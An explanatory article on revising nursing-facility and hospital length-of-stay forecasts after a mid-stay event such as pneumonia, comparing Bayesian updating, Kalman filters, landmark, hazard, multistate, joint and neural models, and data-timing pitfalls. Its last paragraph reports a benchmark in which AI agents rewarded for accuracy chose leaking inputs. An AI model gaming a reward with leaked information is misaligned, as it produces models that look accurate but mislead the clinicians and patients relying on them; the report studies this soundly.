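Discharges from American nursing facilities have a similar peak for a different reason. Traditional Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days, after which most patients owe more than $150 a day. Day 20 was the most common day of discharge in the data Werner and colleagues studied, and Penn LDI's *What's Happening at Skilled Nursing Facilities on Day 20?* describes a spike in every subgroup of patients. A forecast based only on how patients recover would not predict this spike.

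Cancer survival shows all three patterns, although there a falling hazard is good news:

- **Constant:** In *Conditional survival to assess prognosis in patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, the chance of surviving another five years stayed between 72.5% and 74.9%, whether patients had just received the diagnosis or had lived with it for ten years.
- **Falling:** *Conditional survival of cancer patients*, an Australian study, put five-year survival with lung cancer, relative to the general population, at 14% at diagnosis and 33% for those who had survived a year.
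- **Rising, then falling:** In *Conditional survival in glioblastoma*, the chance of surviving another year was 51% at diagnosis, 41% a year later and 56% after two years. With only 315 patients at the start, these estimates are rough.

### Weighing a noisy measurement against the base rate

Pneumonia is a distinct event, but much of the evidence during a stay comes from measurements that vary from week to week. Suppose a facility scores how well patients dress, wash and walk, and patients similar to this one gain an average of 10 points a week. Their true rates of progress vary around that average with a standard deviation (SD) of 4. Each patient's measured weekly gain varies around their true rate, again with an SD of 4, because scoring is inexact and patients have good and bad days. This patient gains 2 points in the first week.

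The best estimate of the patient's true rate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its SD. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the formula is

posterior mean = (m/s² + n·x/e²) / (1/s² + n/e²)

Here m is the prior mean, s is its SD, x is the average of n weekly measurements, and e is the SD of a single measurement. After one week, the prior and the measurement have equal precision, so the estimate is 6 points a week, halfway between the prior mean of 10 and the measured gain of 2. After three weeks at 2 points each, the measurements have three quarters of the weight, and the estimate falls to 4. A patient who needs another 30 points to go home safely would take three more weeks at 10 points a week, five at 6, and seven and a half at 4.

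The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and spacecraft from noisy measurements, does the same calculation one step at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K, the Kalman gain, is the old estimate's variance (its SD squared) divided by the sum of that variance and the measurement variance. In the first week K is 16/(16 + 16), or 1/2, and the estimate moves from 10 to 6. The estimate is now more certain, so K falls to 1/3 in the second week and 1/4 in the third. The estimate moves to 4.7 and then to 4, which matches the formula.

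The shrinking gain is correct only if the patient's true rate of progress stays the same. Suppose another patient improves by exactly 10 points a week for three weeks, then catches pneumonia and improves by only 2. After the first three weeks the estimate has an SD of 2, so K is 1/5 and the fourth week's result lowers the estimate to 8.4. But the first three weeks describe the patient before the pneumonia. If the pneumonia makes the true rate as uncertain as it was at admission, K returns to 1/2 and the new estimate is 6 instead. A full Kalman filter allows for such changes by adding uncertainty between measurements. Without that step, a long history makes the forecast slow to respond when something changes.

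### When the base rate should still dominate

One poor week should barely move a forecast from the base rate when weekly measurements are noisy or similar patients vary little. If the SD of a weekly measurement were 12 instead of 4, the same poor week would lower the estimate only from 10 to 9.2. If the measurement SD stayed at 4 but similar patients' true rates had an SD of 1, that week would lower the estimate to 9.5. In either case, several more weeks of poor progress could justify a large revision.

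Events that are common whatever the outcome should also have little effect. Suppose 60% of patients who stay past day 20 have had a bad night's sleep by day 9, compared with 50% of other patients. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a bad night should raise a 25% forecast of a stay past day 20 to 29%.

When an outcome is rare, even strong evidence can leave it unlikely. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a 1% risk to only 9%, though that may well justify closer monitoring.

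### Counting the same evidence twice

With several findings, the standard shortcut is to multiply all their likelihood ratios together. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives this rule for a series of tests:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

The rule works only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same outcome, having one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. Pneumonia and low oxygen fail this condition because pneumonia often causes low oxygen.

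Suppose that by day 9 low oxygen had occurred in 50 of the 250 patients who stayed past day 20 and in 60 of the other 750. Its likelihood ratio on its own is 20% divided by 8%, or 2.5. Multiplying this by pneumonia's likelihood ratio of 3 gives 7.5, which raises the forecast from 25% to 71%. But suppose the records show that 50 of the 90 patients with pneumonia had low oxygen, and that 30 of those 50 stayed past day 20. The right forecast for a patient with both is then 60%, because low oxygen has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 once staff know about the pneumonia.

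The error grows as more signs of the same illness enter the record. A fever, an antibiotic order and a week of poor progress may all reflect one pneumonia. To correct for this, an analyst can take only patients who already have the earlier findings and ask how much more common each new finding is among those with long stays than among the rest. A simpler option is to treat the whole cluster as a single event. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains how to check whether two findings can be treated as independent if enough past outcomes are available, by comparing the forecasts that independence implies with what happened to patients who had both findings.

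When two findings are dependent, multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate or understate how far the forecast should move. For example, a patient with both pneumonia and trouble swallowing may keep inhaling food and falling ill again, so the two findings together could justify a bigger revision than the product of their separate ratios.

Software that runs every day can also count one event repeatedly. If it takes yesterday's 50% as today's prior and finds the same pneumonia in the record, multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 75%, and doing so the next day gives 90%. A continuing illness can supply new evidence, such as a failure to respond to antibiotics, but finding the same diagnosis in the record again is not new evidence.

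### Events that change the reference group

The facility could look up a new base rate for patients with pneumonia on day 9 instead of adjusting the old one. In the example this gives 50%, the same as Bayes' rule, because both calculations use the same 1,000 patients. A new group is often the better choice when an event changes the course of care so much that the old group is no longer a useful comparison. If a patient recovering from a knee operation has a major stroke, the facility should probably base its forecast on stroke patients.

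Restricting the base rate to earlier patients who had the same event leaves a smaller group, which makes the estimate less certain. If only nine earlier patients had pneumonia by day 9 and five of them stayed past day 20, the new base rate is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 86%. Combining the old base rate with a likelihood ratio from a larger set of patients elsewhere may be more reliable.

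An event may also change how the stay is likely to end. *Causes and timing of 30-day rehospitalization from skilled nursing facilities* followed 92,153 nursing-facility stays by older Americans who had been hospitalized with pneumonia. In 20.9% of them, the patient had an unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days. These patients caught pneumonia before they entered the facility, so the figure might differ for someone who catches it there on day 9. Still, any forecast after pneumonia needs to allow for a transfer to the hospital.

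Suppose pneumonia halves the rate of going home to 0.0625 a day and adds a 0.03 daily rate of returning to the hospital. The average remaining stay is then 1/0.0925, or 10.8 days, instead of the 16 it would be without hospital returns. The expected total falls from 25 days to about 20, but only because some patients go back to the hospital. Just 68% of these stays end with the patient going home. A shorter forecast can therefore be bad news, so the family needs to know the chance of each ending as well as the expected number of days.

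Deaths need the same treatment. *Bias due to censoring of deaths when calculating extra length of stay* (Rahman, von Cube and colleagues, 2018) uses the German intensive-care data to examine the common practice of treating patients who die as though they could still have gone home later. Pneumonia lowered the rate of discharge but seemed to have no effect on the daily rate of death. By the paper's formula, applied to the counts in these data at constant rates, the practice would raise the estimated extra stay from 1.8 days to 2.7.

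### Likelihood ratios when data are thin

The facility's own records are the most direct source for a likelihood ratio, but they may contain few relevant cases. With 200 past patients instead of 1,000, the same percentages would mean pneumonia in 9 of 50 long stays and 9 of 150 shorter ones. The likelihood ratio would still be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 7.1. The forecast after pneumonia could be from 30% to 70%, even if the 25% prior is exactly right.

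Published studies can help, since likelihood ratios carry over to new settings better than base rates do. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests for a brain disorder, describes likelihood ratios as largely independent of how common a disease is, and therefore usable across clinical settings. Using a published ratio is less safe for length of stay, because the likelihood ratio for staying past day 20 depends on local discharge policies and payment rules as well as on the illness.

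Published estimates of extra days also vary widely. *Attributable costs of ventilator-associated lower respiratory tract infection (LRTI)* compared 49 infected patients with 49 similar uninfected ones and found that the infected patients stayed in hospital 9 days longer. It cites other studies with results from 2 to 13 days. Adding that range to a 17-day forecast gives 19 to 30 days.

Clinicians' judgment is another source of likelihood ratios. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* presents software that combines a clinician's intuition with likelihood ratios to diagnose genetic diseases. A nursing facility could more simply ask experienced staff how many of 100 patients who stay past day 20 have had pneumonia by day 9, and how many of 100 who leave sooner have. The likelihood ratio is the first answer divided by the second. Staff then don't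 have to judge directly how far to revise the forecast, which people tend to do badly.

Precision weighting can combine such a judgment with a small set of records by averaging the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios, with more weight on the more precise estimate. Suppose staff think the ratio is about 2 and are 95% sure it is between 1 and 4. Combining this with the estimate of 3 from the 200 records gives about 2.3, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0. The forecast after pneumonia becomes 44%, with a plausible range of 31% to 57%.

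Often the decision doesn't require an exact figure. The facility might postpone a patient's home-care arrangements if the chance of staying past day 20 reached 40%. With a prior of 25%, a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough to reach that threshold, so staff only have to judge whether pneumonia is at least twice as common among patients who stay past day 20 as among those who leave sooner.

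## Choosing a model that recomputes its forecast

A likelihood ratio works well for one event on one day. But during a stay a patient may catch pneumonia, recover, fall and start a new drug, and nobody can work out a separate ratio for every combination. A statistical model can estimate from past patients how such events changed what happened next, and then recompute the forecast each morning. The options range from a regression an analyst could fit in an afternoon to neural networks trained on the records of more than a hundred million people. So far, the evidence gives a nursing facility little reason to start with a neural network.

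### Landmark models

A landmark time is a fixed point in the stay, such as day 9, at which a model makes forecasts for everyone still there. To build the model, an analyst takes past patients who were still in the facility on day 9, records what staff knew about each of them that day, and fits an ordinary regression to what happened next. With logistic regression, the equation is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

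Here p is the chance of staying past day 20, each x is a fact about the patient on day 9, and each β is a weight that the regression estimates.

Suppose pneumonia is the only input, coded 1 for patients who have had it by day 9 and 0 for the rest. Fitting the regression to the facility's 1,000 past patients gives β₀ = −1.24 and β₁ = 1.24. The forecast is 50% with pneumonia and 22.5% without, the same as Bayes' rule gave. The regression is more useful with several inputs. If low oxygen is also an input, the regression estimates the weight of each finding among patients who are alike on the other finding, which avoids most of the double counting that comes from multiplying separate likelihood ratios.

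The day-9 model is no use on day 10. The analyst could fit a new model for each day, but few patients remain late in a stay. A landmark supermodel gets around this by stacking the data for all the days and fitting one equation to them. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction*, used this form to forecast bloodstream infections in hospital patients with a catheter in a large vein:

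log[p(s) / (1 − p(s))] = β₀ + γ₁(s/30) + γ₂(s/30)² + β·Z(s)

In this equation, s is the landmark day, p(s) is the chance of an infection in the following seven days, and Z(s) is the list of inputs as they stood on day s. The two γ terms let the base rate change during the stay. The weights in β are the same every day unless the analyst adds a term that lets one vary, as Gao and colleagues did for the weight on being in intensive care. A nursing facility could use the same equation to forecast whether a patient will still be there in a week.

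A patient who stays 17 days contributes a row of data for each day, so the rows are not independent. Confidence intervals have to allow for that, and a patient's rows must all go into the same set, either training or test.

The model first takes the pneumonia into account at the next landmark, when the pneumonia input changes from 0 to 1. With daily landmarks that is the next morning, but with weekly ones it could be day 14. If the input is defined as "pneumonia at any time in this stay," a patient who recovered from pneumonia on day 2 gets the same forecast as one who fell ill this morning. An input for pneumonia in the past three days would distinguish them.

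Landmark models suit decisions made at regular times about a fixed period ahead, such as a weekly coverage review. They need no assumption about how the illness will develop after day 9, because the 50% is already an average over past patients who recovered quickly and those who didn't.

### Discrete-time hazard models

A discrete-time hazard model estimates the chance that a stay will end on each day, among patients who are still there. Wang, Bowring and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Predicting from Dynamic Models for COVID-19 Patient Monitoring*, fitted one with three possible endings: discharge, death and being put on a ventilator. In simplified notation, it is

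log[hₖ(t) / h₀(t)] = aₖ(t) + bₖ·X + cₖ·Z(t)

where hₖ(t) is the chance that the stay ends in way k on day t, and h₀(t) is the chance of another day in the hospital. X holds facts that don't change, such as age, and Z(t) holds the latest measurements and their recent trend. To look further ahead, the model multiplies the daily chances of staying:

Pr(still there after day u) = [1 − h(t+1)] × [1 − h(t+2)] × … × [1 − h(u)]

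with h(t) as the total chance of leaving on day t in any way.

If pneumonia halves the daily chance of leaving from 12% to 6%, the chance of staying past day 20 rises from 25% to 51%, nearly the same revision as before. This assumes the pneumonia slows recovery until day 20. If its effect ends after a week, the chance rises only to 39%.

Unlike a landmark model, this kind of model therefore needs a forecast of its own inputs. The analyst can hold the inputs at today's values, which is simple but assumes that a sick patient will stay sick indefinitely and a well one will not develop pneumonia. Wang and colleagues instead built a second model to predict how pulse, temperature and oxygen levels would change, then ran its simulated measurements through the daily equation.

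They also tried a version that estimates how measurements usually look in the days before a discharge, a death or a move to a ventilator, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out which outcome a new patient's measurements point to. This applies the likelihood-ratio method to a whole series of measurements.

Wang and colleagues compared the two versions' forecasts on days 0, 2, 4 and 8, using records of 1,678 Covid patients at Johns Hopkins. The versions were about equally good at separating patients who would go home from those who would need a ventilator or die, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.87. Neither was well calibrated. The calibration measure should be about 1 if the forecast and actual numbers of events differ only by chance, but it was between 8 and 14 for the forward version and between 2 and 33 for the backward version. The backward version did worst on day 2, when it forecast too few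 discharges after day 10.

The paper traces one randomly chosen patient, a woman over 75. After she had spent two days in the hospital, the backward version gave her a 64% chance of discharge and a 24% chance of death. After ten days, those chances were 28.5% and 55%. She went home on day 13. Outcomes given a 28.5% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time, so her discharge doesn't prove that the revision was a mistake. But a chart showing that forecasts change with new measurements isn't evidence that they change in the right direction.

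### When a stay can end in more than one way

Death and discharge are competing outcomes because either one ends the stay. Censoring deaths means treating patients who die as though they could still have gone home later, and this practice inflated the extra days in the German intensive-care data. Censoring is reasonable when a study closes before a patient leaves. But Andersen and colleagues point out that when deaths are censored, the result describes a population in which nobody dies of the competing cause, which is rarely the population anyone wants to know about.

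Suppose that, after pneumonia, patients in a facility go home at a rate of 0.0625 a day and die at a rate of 0.02 a day. The chance of going home within three weeks is then 62%, but an analyst who censored the deaths would estimate it at 73%. The analyst's model would also imply that every patient eventually goes home, when 24% die in the facility.

To avoid this, the model has to add up the chance of each ending separately:

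Pr(home by day u) = Σ Pr(still there after day s − 1) × h_home(s), for s from t + 1 to u

Both deaths and discharges lower the chance that a patient is still admitted, so a patient who has died can't count as a future discharge.

Gao and colleagues measured how much this matters in 30,862 periods of catheter use at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, 970 of which led to a bloodstream infection. Discharge, death and removal of the catheter all end the risk. The team compared five kinds of regression, each forecasting the seven-day risk from the same 21 inputs, and repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of the data.

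The Cox model, a standard survival regression, censored the competing outcomes. For forecasts made when the catheter was inserted, it predicted about 1.7 times as many infections as occurred, and its AUROC was about 0.65. The other four methods had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.72 and predicted close to the correct total number of infections. Logistic regression, one of the four, avoids the overprediction because it counts a patient who goes home or dies without an infection as a "no."

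Gao and colleagues then recomputed the forecasts daily for up to 30 days. The supermodels other than Cox peaked on day 5, with AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.747. Separate models for each day performed worse than the supermodels from day 10 and had fitting problems from day 14, as fewer patients remained. Until day 7, all the supermodels also gave forecasts that were too close to the average, which made them too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk ones. A statistical model can therefore give new evidence too little weight, much as people do.

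The rise from 0.72 to 0.747 doesn't isolate the benefit of updating, because the patients still at risk on day 5 were not the same group as those at the start and may have been easier or harder to tell apart. A fair comparison would score the original and updated forecasts on the same patients, those still at risk on day 5. It would also score the original model adjusted only for the days elapsed, to separate the value of new measurements from the value of knowing that the patient is still at risk.

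### Multistate models

A multistate model represents a complication as a state that patients can enter and leave. For a nursing facility, the states might be "no pneumonia," "pneumonia" and "recovered," along with endings such as discharge home, transfer to a hospital and death. The analyst estimates a daily rate for each possible move between states. The German intensive-care figures on pneumonia came from such a model.

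When the patient catches pneumonia on day 9, the model moves the patient to the pneumonia state and applies that state's rates. Suppose, leaving out deaths and hospital transfers, that patients go home at a rate of 0.125 a day without pneumonia and 0.0625 a day with it. They catch pneumonia at a rate of 0.01 a day, recover after a week on average, and then go home at the old rate. Just before the patient catches pneumonia, the expected total stay is 17.2 days, slightly more than 17 because it includes the chance of falling ill. It then rises to 19.4 days. The model doesn't need a separate forecast of its inputs because it already includes falling ill and recovering.

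In the simplest version, the rates depend only on the current state, so a patient on the first day of pneumonia has the same chance of going home the next day as one on the tenth day, which is wrong. The analyst can let the rates vary with time since the illness began, or split the state into early and late pneumonia, but each addition needs more data. Only 90 of the facility's 1,000 past patients had pneumonia by day 9. If one in ten of those died there, the estimated death rate after pneumonia would be based on nine deaths.

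This model is the best choice when a few well-defined complications change the course of a stay and planners want to know which path a patient is likely to take. It becomes unmanageable with twenty possible complications.

### Joint models

Some evidence comes as a series of noisy measurements, such as weekly mobility scores. A joint model fits two equations together, one for the measurement and one for the outcome:

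y(t) = m(t) + ε(t)

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(γ·x + α·m(t))

The recorded value y(t) is the patient's true level m(t) plus random error ε(t). The true level follows an average curve adjusted for the individual patient. The hazard h(t) depends on a baseline rate h₀(t), fixed facts x such as age, and the true level. The weight α shows how strongly the true level affects the outcome.

Suppose each extra point of mobility raises the rate of going home by about 2%, so that α is 0.02, and the pneumonia lowers a patient's score by 20 points. If the whole drop is real and lasting, the expected remaining stay rises from 8 days to 11.9. If the model attributes half of the drop to measurement error, the expected stay rises to only 9.8 days. As with the Kalman filter, discounting part of the drop can delay the forecast's response to a sudden illness, especially if the model assumes that true levels follow a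 smooth curve.

The pneumonia does not appear in these two equations and affects the forecast only through the score. He describes an extension for other inputs that change over time, but pneumonia doesn't fit it because the extension is meant for external inputs, such as air pollution, whose course doesn't depend on what happens to the patient.

A different kind of joint model can use events, such as hospital admissions, directly. In *Dynamic prediction of death risk given a renewal hospitalization process*, Pérez-Izquierdo, Barrio and Esteban (2024) followed 512 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Their model assumes each person has an unobserved level of frailty that affects both the rate of hospital admissions and the rate of death. Each admission is evidence of frailty, so it raises the forecast risk of death.

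The timing of admissions matters as well as their number. If the risk of another admission falls with time since the last one, the model predicts fewer admissions for someone with one long quiet spell than for someone whose admissions are evenly spaced. Two admissions close together after a quiet spell are therefore stronger evidence of frailty than evenly spaced ones. Pérez-Izquierdo and colleagues found that clustered admissions raised the forecast risk of death in their patients, which a simpler model that only counted admissions would have missed.

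The most favorable comparison of a joint model with a static one is in *Dynamic Prediction for Hospital Readmission in Patients with Chronic Heart Failure* (Farina, Mercier and colleagues, 2025). The joint model used repeated blood tests for NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, to forecast death or readmission for heart failure in 1,804 patients. The benchmark was an ordinary survival model that used a single test result. For the first 180 days after discharge, the benchmark's time-averaged Brier score was slightly better, at 0.133 against 0.138. For the next 180 days, after the joint model had taken in new tests, it scored 0.101 and the benchmark scored 0.227.

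That second gap looks too large to be entirely due to the blood tests. Judging by the paper's event counts, roughly a quarter of patients who reached day 180 without an event had one in the next 180 days. Forecasting 25% for all of these patients would score about 0.19, which is better than the benchmark. The benchmark may not have allowed for the six months the patients had already gone without an event. If so, much of the gain came from accounting for elapsed time, which a far simpler correction would also have done.

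The choice of patients is also a problem. Farina and colleagues included only people with at least two blood tests after discharge and before any readmission or death, so someone readmitted in the first week would rarely qualify. Andersen and colleagues advise against this, saying patients must meet the inclusion criteria by the time they enter a study. The 1,804 patients came from a database of about 400,000. Farina and colleagues acknowledge a substantial risk of selection bias and call the work a proof of concept.

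A joint model is worth the extra effort when staff repeat an informative but noisy measurement, and when the gaps between measurements are irregular. The simpler models respond more directly to a distinct event such as pneumonia.

### Neural sequence models

Neural networks can take in a patient's whole history without an analyst deciding in advance which features matter. Dynamic-DeepHit, a network in He's review, processes the measurements in order and keeps a running summary. Separate parts of the network then use the summary to estimate the probability of each ending on each future day. As the stay continues, the model divides these probabilities by the chance that the patient would still be there, the same correction as in conditional survival. MATCH-Net, another network in the review, also takes account of which measurements are missing, since the absence of a test can be informative.

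The pneumonia is one more entry in the sequence, and the network estimates from the training data how much weight to give it and how that weight depends on the rest of the record. To do this, it needs many examples of similar patients. The gain over statistical models can be small. An earlier machine-learning method from the Johns Hopkins group had an AUROC of 0.89 for forecasts one day ahead, while the two statistical models had 0.86 and 0.87.

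A model that reads a sequence of events can still make a forecast that it never updates. Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Hospitalization Length of Stay Prediction using Patient Event Sequences*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 48,177 emergency admissions to a Danish hospital. Its forecasts were off by an average of 3.4 days, compared with 3.6 to 4.2 for older methods. But Hansen and colleagues removed every event after the first 24 hours, so the model could not take into account a pneumonia that developed on day 9. Forecasting only from admission data remains common. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026) describes a model built from 120,354 hospital admissions that predicts stays of more than a week. It has an AUROC of 0.82 but misses 36% of the long stays.

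Direct comparisons between daily and admission-only forecasts of length of stay seem to be scarce, but one recent model was trained to do more than count down. *EHR2Path* (2025) simulates a hospital stay step by step and takes the remaining hours in each unit as an input. To stop the model from simply subtracting the hours that have passed, its developers removed this input from half of the training examples and added random errors of up to 20% to the rest.

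This may not be enough for a large shock. In training, the countdown was either absent or within 20% of the truth, so the model could rely on it whenever it was present. A pneumonia that doubles the remaining stay makes the countdown wrong by much more than that. The risk is greatest when the pneumonia occurs partway through a simulation. If the real patient develops pneumonia, the hospital can start a new simulation, which begins without a countdown.

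### Models that simulate a patient's future

The newest models treat a health record much as a language model treats text. They convert it into a sequence of tokens, which are codes for events such as diagnoses, test results and gaps in time, and learn to predict the next token. The model simulates one possible future for the patient by repeatedly drawing a next token. If 30 of 100 simulated futures include a stay past day 20, the forecast is 30%.

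The same model can forecast death, length of stay and readmission without separate training for each. Competing outcomes also need no separate handling, because a simulated patient who dies can't later be discharged. If the real patient catches pneumonia, the hospital adds it to the record and reruns the simulations.

These forecasts vary by chance. With 100 simulations and a true figure of 25%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two days' forecasts has a standard error of about 6. With 20 simulations, the standard error of the difference is 14 points, so an overnight rise from 25% to 35% could be pure noise. Anyone who wants to act on revisions therefore needs far more simulations than someone who only wants a good average score.

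*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024) introduced ETHOS, an early model of this kind. In *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) built a risk system called ARES on ETHOS, using the records of about 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital. For predictions made at admission, ARES had an AUROC of 0.936 for death in the hospital and 0.849 for a stay of more than ten days, compared with 0.887 and 0.815 for a conventional machine-learning model.

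ARES can recompute its risk estimates after every event, and the paper shows this for a patient who later died. When a lactate test appeared in the record, the combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 0.41 to 0.56, then fell back when the result was only moderately high. Later, a code for inserting a breathing tube raised the risk of intensive care to almost 1. These changes look sensible, but Renc and colleagues scored the system's accuracy on these outcomes only at admission, so they did not test whether the revisions improved the forecasts.

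Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, has trained much bigger models on Cosmos, its collection of de-identified patient records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) described the first series. The latest version, introduced in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026), has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on the records of 172 million patients. Its forecasts at admission of adults' length of stay were off by an average of 2.77 days, compared with 2.85 for its predecessor. The mortality forecasts for hospital patients were also made at the start of the stay.

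Several details would matter on day 9:

- **Missing signs:** The vital signs in the model's input are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index. Fever and low oxygen readings are not among them, so the model might not register a pneumonia until a diagnosis, laboratory result or antibiotic order appeared.
- **Discarded futures:** The length-of-stay forecast is the median of 20 simulations, leaving out any that hit a length limit before discharge. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that this disproportionately removes long and eventful stays, which are the ones that pneumonia makes more likely.
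- **Growing records:** One method of letting the model handle longer histories caused it to omit the ends of stays as the record grew, which made length-of-stay forecasts worse. The developers replaced it. A test at admission alone could miss a fault like this, because a patient's record is longer on day 9.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) also starts its simulations at admission. It simulates 14-day futures for 670 patients and compares the simulated group with the real one on measures such as length of stay and use of organ support. A model that matches group averages is useful for planning beds, but it could still respond badly to what happens to individual patients. The paper also checks how much patients vary. This test is stricter, but it doesn't show whether the forecast changed correctly after an event. Delphi-2M, a related model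 from 2025, simulates the diseases people may develop over years, which is a different task.

### Which model to start with

For most nursing facilities, a landmark supermodel or a discrete-time hazard model with separate endings for home, hospital and death is the sensible first choice. Gao and colleagues found little difference between methods once they handled competing outcomes properly, and the Johns Hopkins results are consistent with this. A simple model is also easier to check, because an analyst can look up the weight on pneumonia and compare it with what happened to past patients. A facility whose software supplier offers an event-stream model should compare its day-9 forecasts with those of a simple model before paying for it.

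| Model | How the day-9 pneumonia enters | Main assumption or weakness | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | As a changed input at the next landmark | Weights stay similar across days unless the analyst lets them vary | Decisions come at regular times and look a fixed distance ahead |
| Discrete-time hazard | As a changed input that alters each later day's chance of leaving | Needs future values of its inputs | Staff want a full forecast of when and how the stay will end |
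| Multistate | As a move to a new state with its own rates | Needs enough past cases for every move | A few complications change the course of care |
| Joint | Through its effect on a repeated measurement | True levels follow a smooth curve | Measurements are informative, noisy and irregular |
| Neural sequence | As a new entry in the patient's history | Needs many similar cases, and its weights are hard to inspect | Records are large and detailed, and simpler models fall short |
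| Event-stream simulation | As new tokens, followed by fresh simulations | Random variation between runs; published tests mostly start at admission | A supplier provides it and local tests on later days support it |

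## Getting new evidence into the model correctly and in time

A model that recomputes every morning can still get the day 9 forecast wrong. The pneumonia may not be in its data yet, or the past records it learned from may make pneumonia look more or less serious than it is. Developers often miss these faults because they test on stored records, where staff have since filled in the gaps.

### Events that reach the record late

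A nurse may enter a wound-care observation at 10:13 and give its time as 8:20. Anyone who later extracts the data will see 8:20, although a forecast made at 9:00 could not have used the observation. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and describes longer delays. A positive blood culture result often appears more than a day after the nurse took the sample. Coders usually assign diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left, and the codes have no timestamp.

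Suppose the nursing facility trains its model on those codes. Of the 1,000 past patients who were still there on day 9, the codes show pneumonia in 90 of the 250 who stayed past day 20 and in 60 of the other 750. Only 90 of these 150 pneumonia patients had it by day 9. The model therefore forecasts a 60% chance of staying past day 20 for patients with a pneumonia code and 19% for those without one. But current patients have no codes yet on day 9, so they all get 19%, including those with pneumonia, whose actual chance is 50%. If a programmer takes pneumonia from the nursing chart instead, the forecast for those patients rises to 60%, which is too high because the model also learned from cases that began after day 9.

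This problem shows up as an input that is common in stored records and nearly always blank in live ones. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse a model performed on live data when making daily forecasts of a gut infection at the University of Michigan's hospital. On stored records from 2019–20, its AUROC was 0.778 and its Brier score 0.163. Running live the next year, it scored 0.767 and 0.189, and only the Brier difference is clearly more than chance. The researchers extracted the live year's data again once the stored version was complete, so they could separate the effect of the data supply from that of new patients and practices. Most of the gap came from how and when the data arrived, even though the live year fell during the pandemic.

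The remedy is to store both when each item happened and when it entered the record. Albu and colleagues advise using the entry time for a model's inputs and the event time for outcomes. If the entry time is lost, an analyst can assume that a nurse's observation arrived at the end of the shift and a code at the end of the stay. They also recommend a replay test, which feeds past stays through the software step by step and checks that the inputs match those calculated from the complete record.

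Some timing errors have little effect. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a simulator of intensive-care patients, reports that about 10% of notes had timestamps earlier than their creation. Moving every note to its filing time changed a comparison model's average AUROC only from 0.844 to 0.843. But the data included only the type of each note, and the text could have revealed much more information too early.

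### Old values that look current

When a measurement is missing, software often reuses the last one. Suppose a patient's oxygen level is a healthy 96% on Friday evening, pneumonia sets in on Saturday, and nobody enters another reading until Monday. The model's Saturday and Sunday forecasts look new but still use Friday's 96%. Albu and colleagues note that hospitals record some items less often when fewer staff are working, so weekends are a particular risk.

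Reusing values also distorts what the model learns. Suppose 2% of patients with a fresh normal reading go to the hospital the next day, compared with 6% of those whose last normal reading is a day old. If four in five of these readings are fresh and the model isn't given their age, it will forecast 2.8% for both groups.

Stale values show up as inputs that stay identical for days, or as forecasts that are flat all weekend and jump on Monday. The developer can fix this by adding the age of each reading as an input and treating readings older than some limit as missing, with the same rules in training and in live use.

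Default values need the same scrutiny. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a hospital model that treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. That is right for most patients, but it makes a patient whose supplemental oxygen hasn't been charted yet look healthier than they are.

### An admission model on day 9

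An admission model rerun with day-9 data still makes a prediction for a patient who has just been admitted. If the software returns 19 days, that is the typical stay of someone who *arrived* in this condition, not this patient's total stay or the number of days left.

The same finding can also mean something different later in a hospital stay. Suppose that on the day after an operation, 60% of patients who will stay past day 20 need help walking, compared with 40% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. By day 9, the figures are 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. With a prior of 25%, a model that still uses the day-1 ratio on day 9 gives a patient who needs help walking a 33% chance of a long stay, when the correct figure is 63%.

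How often this happens is unclear. When Gao and colleagues tested each of their inputs, only the weight on being in intensive care clearly changed over time. Even if the weights stay the same, the base rate will change. An admission model used on later days will typically match outcomes well on day 1 and then drift away from them, so developers should check calibration separately for each day. Training on data from later days, as landmark models do, fixes the problem.

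### Information from after the forecast

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that nobody could have had at the time of the forecast. The late pneumonia codes are one example. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a plainer one. The team's earlier model, which forecast deaths after 48 hours in intensive care, had been using each patient's total time in the unit, the same quantity that a length-of-stay model is meant to forecast. The team removed that input and replaced all their earlier results.

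AI agents that build models can make this mistake without a person noticing. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the inputs for models that predict death in the hospital, and rewarded them for accuracy. Without a rule about timing, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking inputs in all ten runs. When the instructions limited them to what was known at admission, neither did so in any run. But in tests a month earlier, the same kind of instruction failed in nine of ten runs with another DeepSeek model and four of ten with GPT-4o. A simple selection program with no language model also picked leaking inputs, so the reward alone seems enough to cause the problem.

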